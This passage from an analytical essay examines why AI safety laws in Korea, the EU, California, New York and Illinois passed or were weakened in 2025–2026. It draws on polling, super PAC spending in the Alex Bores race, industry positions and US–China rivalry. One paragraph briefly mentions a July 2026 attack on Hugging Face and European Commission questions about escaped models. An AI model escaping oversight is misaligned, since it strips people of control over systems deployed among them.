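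Market size doesn't explain Korea's law well. Korea's market is much smaller, so a foreign developer would lose less by leaving, yet Korea passed a general AI law before almost anyone else. Imitation is a better explanation. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that other countries would adopt parts of the EU's approach, and Korea's ministry did start from the EU model. But Korea avoided some of the EU's stricter requirements, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* points out, and its compute threshold matches California's.

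Few other countries have copied the AI Act, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects governments to borrow selectively from each other because none yet knows which AI rules work. Crum's account describes Korea better than the Brussels effect does.

### What American voters want

In March 2025, before California passed SB 53, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 voters a similar question about possibly giving up the lead to China, and a majority again chose stricter rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

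Gallup found even broader support. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. However, the question was about "maintaining" rules, which may sound safer than adding new ones.

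Other polls left China out of the main question. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters what AI regulation should prioritise, and 80% chose protecting the public interest while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In September, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

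Support weakens when people are asked about slowing down. In a Politico poll from the same month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries (Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Laws like SB 53 avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to slow down.

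AI regulation is popular, but few people base their vote on it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. Politicians can therefore ignore the majority on AI at little risk. Public opinion also can't explain why the federal government and California moved in opposite directions in 2025, and these polls don't measure the views of voters in Europe or Korea.

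### The campaign against Alex Bores

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a federal law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge (2026)), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

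Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Rogelberg puts all spending by groups that favour AI safety at $19 million. Newsday reported that Bores warned the campaign against him would deter other lawmakers.

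Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. The result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation or that the industry's money decided the race.

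It did not stop new laws either. Illinois's governor signed a stricter frontier AI law two weeks later, and New York legislators proposed the RAISE Act 2.0 in October. Sledge found in late October that the networks had become more cautious and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November.

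This money came too late to explain the first laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two months before Leading the Future started, and California's passed SB 53 only weeks after. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network was a response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

### Accidents and alarming abilities

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came after the EU, Korea, California and New York had passed their laws. It is also unlikely to have influenced Illinois's law, which the governor signed at the start of that month. The attack better explains later actions, including California's suit against OpenAI, the European Commission's questions about escaped models and the proposal for a RAISE Act 2.0.

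Fear of what models might soon do could have helped earlier, but it was probably not the main reason these rules passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that evidence of both capabilities and risks had grown over the previous year, especially for biological weapons. However, California's legislature had passed the much stricter SB 1047 in August 2024, when there was less evidence. If alarm had been the main cause, the later bill, SB 53, should have been the stricter one.

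Harm to identifiable victims did come first in two narrower areas. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death three months before a California senator introduced SB 243, and the EU added its ban on sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal.

### Low costs and willing companies

In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. The companies that train these models can afford a compliance team, and most had already published a safety framework. SB 53 also lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is similar.

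Developers and industry groups took these positions:

| Law | Supported or accepted | Opposed or wanted weaker |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anthropic, tentatively, after amendments | OpenAI and other large technology companies |
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic; OpenAI only after Newsom signed it | California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups |
| New York's RAISE Act | Tech:NYC welcomed the final version | NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta |
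| EU code of practice | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in full; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
| EU high-risk rules | No leading developer campaigned to keep the original date | More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a pause |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | No leading developer campaigned for it | Start-ups, a big-business federation and American technology groups |

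Companies oppose some rules more than others. Mistral AI signed the EU code but wanted the high-risk rules paused. A company's position can also differ from its trade association's. Google and Amazon signed the EU code the same summer that their trade association, NetChoice, asked for a veto in New York.

Many of these rules survived because they cost companies less to follow. California dropped mandatory audits and New York dropped its ban on risky releases, but both states passed publishing and reporting requirements. The EU kept its requirements for a small number of model developers on schedule but delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which affect many more companies.

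Rules that cost companies little are easier to pass, but they still need politicians who want them. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, even though it applied to few companies and mainly required reports. Costlier rules can also pass, as when Illinois required annual audits.

### Can safety rules help a country compete?

Some scholars and officials argue that governments can pursue both safety and competitiveness. Crum argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust by themselves, so regulation helps them by giving customers a reason to trust their products. Customers then use AI more, and companies that meet high standards may gain an advantage. The EU's AI Act lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes, and Korea's act has "Establishment of Trust" in its title.

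The evidence that rules create trust in AI is weak. Vigers and Lall found that 31% of American adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46% of people who use it. Trust may lead people to use AI, or using AI may lead them to trust it, but neither would show that rules create trust.

A poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries found that most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin (2026), *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). This suggests that being seen as ahead does not automatically win trust. But people may distrust Chinese AI because of China's government rather than its AI rules, which include binding security assessments.

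EU officials do not seem fully convinced either that strict rules make companies more competitive, since they presented a delay as a step towards competitiveness. The argument about trust probably did more to help politicians defend these laws than to persuade them to vote in favour.

### What rivalry changed

Competition came up in different ways when governments weakened or delayed their rules:

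| Rule | What became weaker | How competition came up | Evidence that rivalry between states mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No audits, lower fines | Industry groups mentioned DeepSeek and foreign spying, but did not argue that California would lose a race | Weak |
| New York's RAISE Act | No ban on risky releases, lower fines, later start | Industry groups mainly cited innovation and conflicting state rules | Weak |
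| EU high-risk rules | Start delayed by 12 to 16 months | EU institutions cited competitiveness | Moderate |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Narrow decree, no fines for at least a year | Start-ups cited the burden; the science minister later cited the need to catch up | Moderate |
| Biden's reporting duty | Repealed | Republicans cited innovation; Trump's next order cited American leadership | Moderate |
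| US voluntary testing scheme | Government access cut from 90 to 30 days | Trump cited the lead over China | Strong |

Foreign rivalry was most prominent in arguments about timing and the general burden on industry. It had little to do with the lower fines in California and New York. Industry groups in California could have made the same complaint about fines even if there had been no foreign competitor.

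The EU also faced direct American pressure. According to CEPA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposed delay did not go far enough and that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* adds that Europeans feared a smaller American military presence. It also describes pressure from within the EU, where the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying and Poland and Denmark supported deregulation.

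These threats make it more plausible that the United States influenced the omnibus, but Washington got only part of what it wanted, because the final law kept the duties for developers such as OpenAI and Google. Yielding to tariff threats would also be different from weakening rules for fear of losing the AI race.

The record suggests that rivalry makes some rules, but not all, looser than they would otherwise be, though by an unknown amount. The evidence is stronger for national governments and the EU than for American states. One possible reason is that presidents and ministers are responsible for national power, while state legislators worry more about local jobs and companies. Rivalry has also led to restrictions, as when Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic partly because of fears about foreign militaries.

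### Why there is no clean test

These cases can't isolate the effect of rivalry, because every government faced the same race at the same time. Isolating it would require comparing similar governments that differ only in how much rivalry they face. New York also took most of its text from California, and Illinois followed both, so their three similar laws are not independent results.

Comparing the same country before and after a shock also does little to isolate the effect of rivalry. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order, so any later change in federal policy could reflect alarm about China, the new government or both. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill before R1 and signed one after it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry simply discouraged regulation, but the second bill was also much weaker.

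Comparing the drafts of many bills would not separate the effects of rivalry from those of lobbying either. Legislators may give a patriotic reason for a change they made to please a local employer, or cite drafting problems when their real concern is China.
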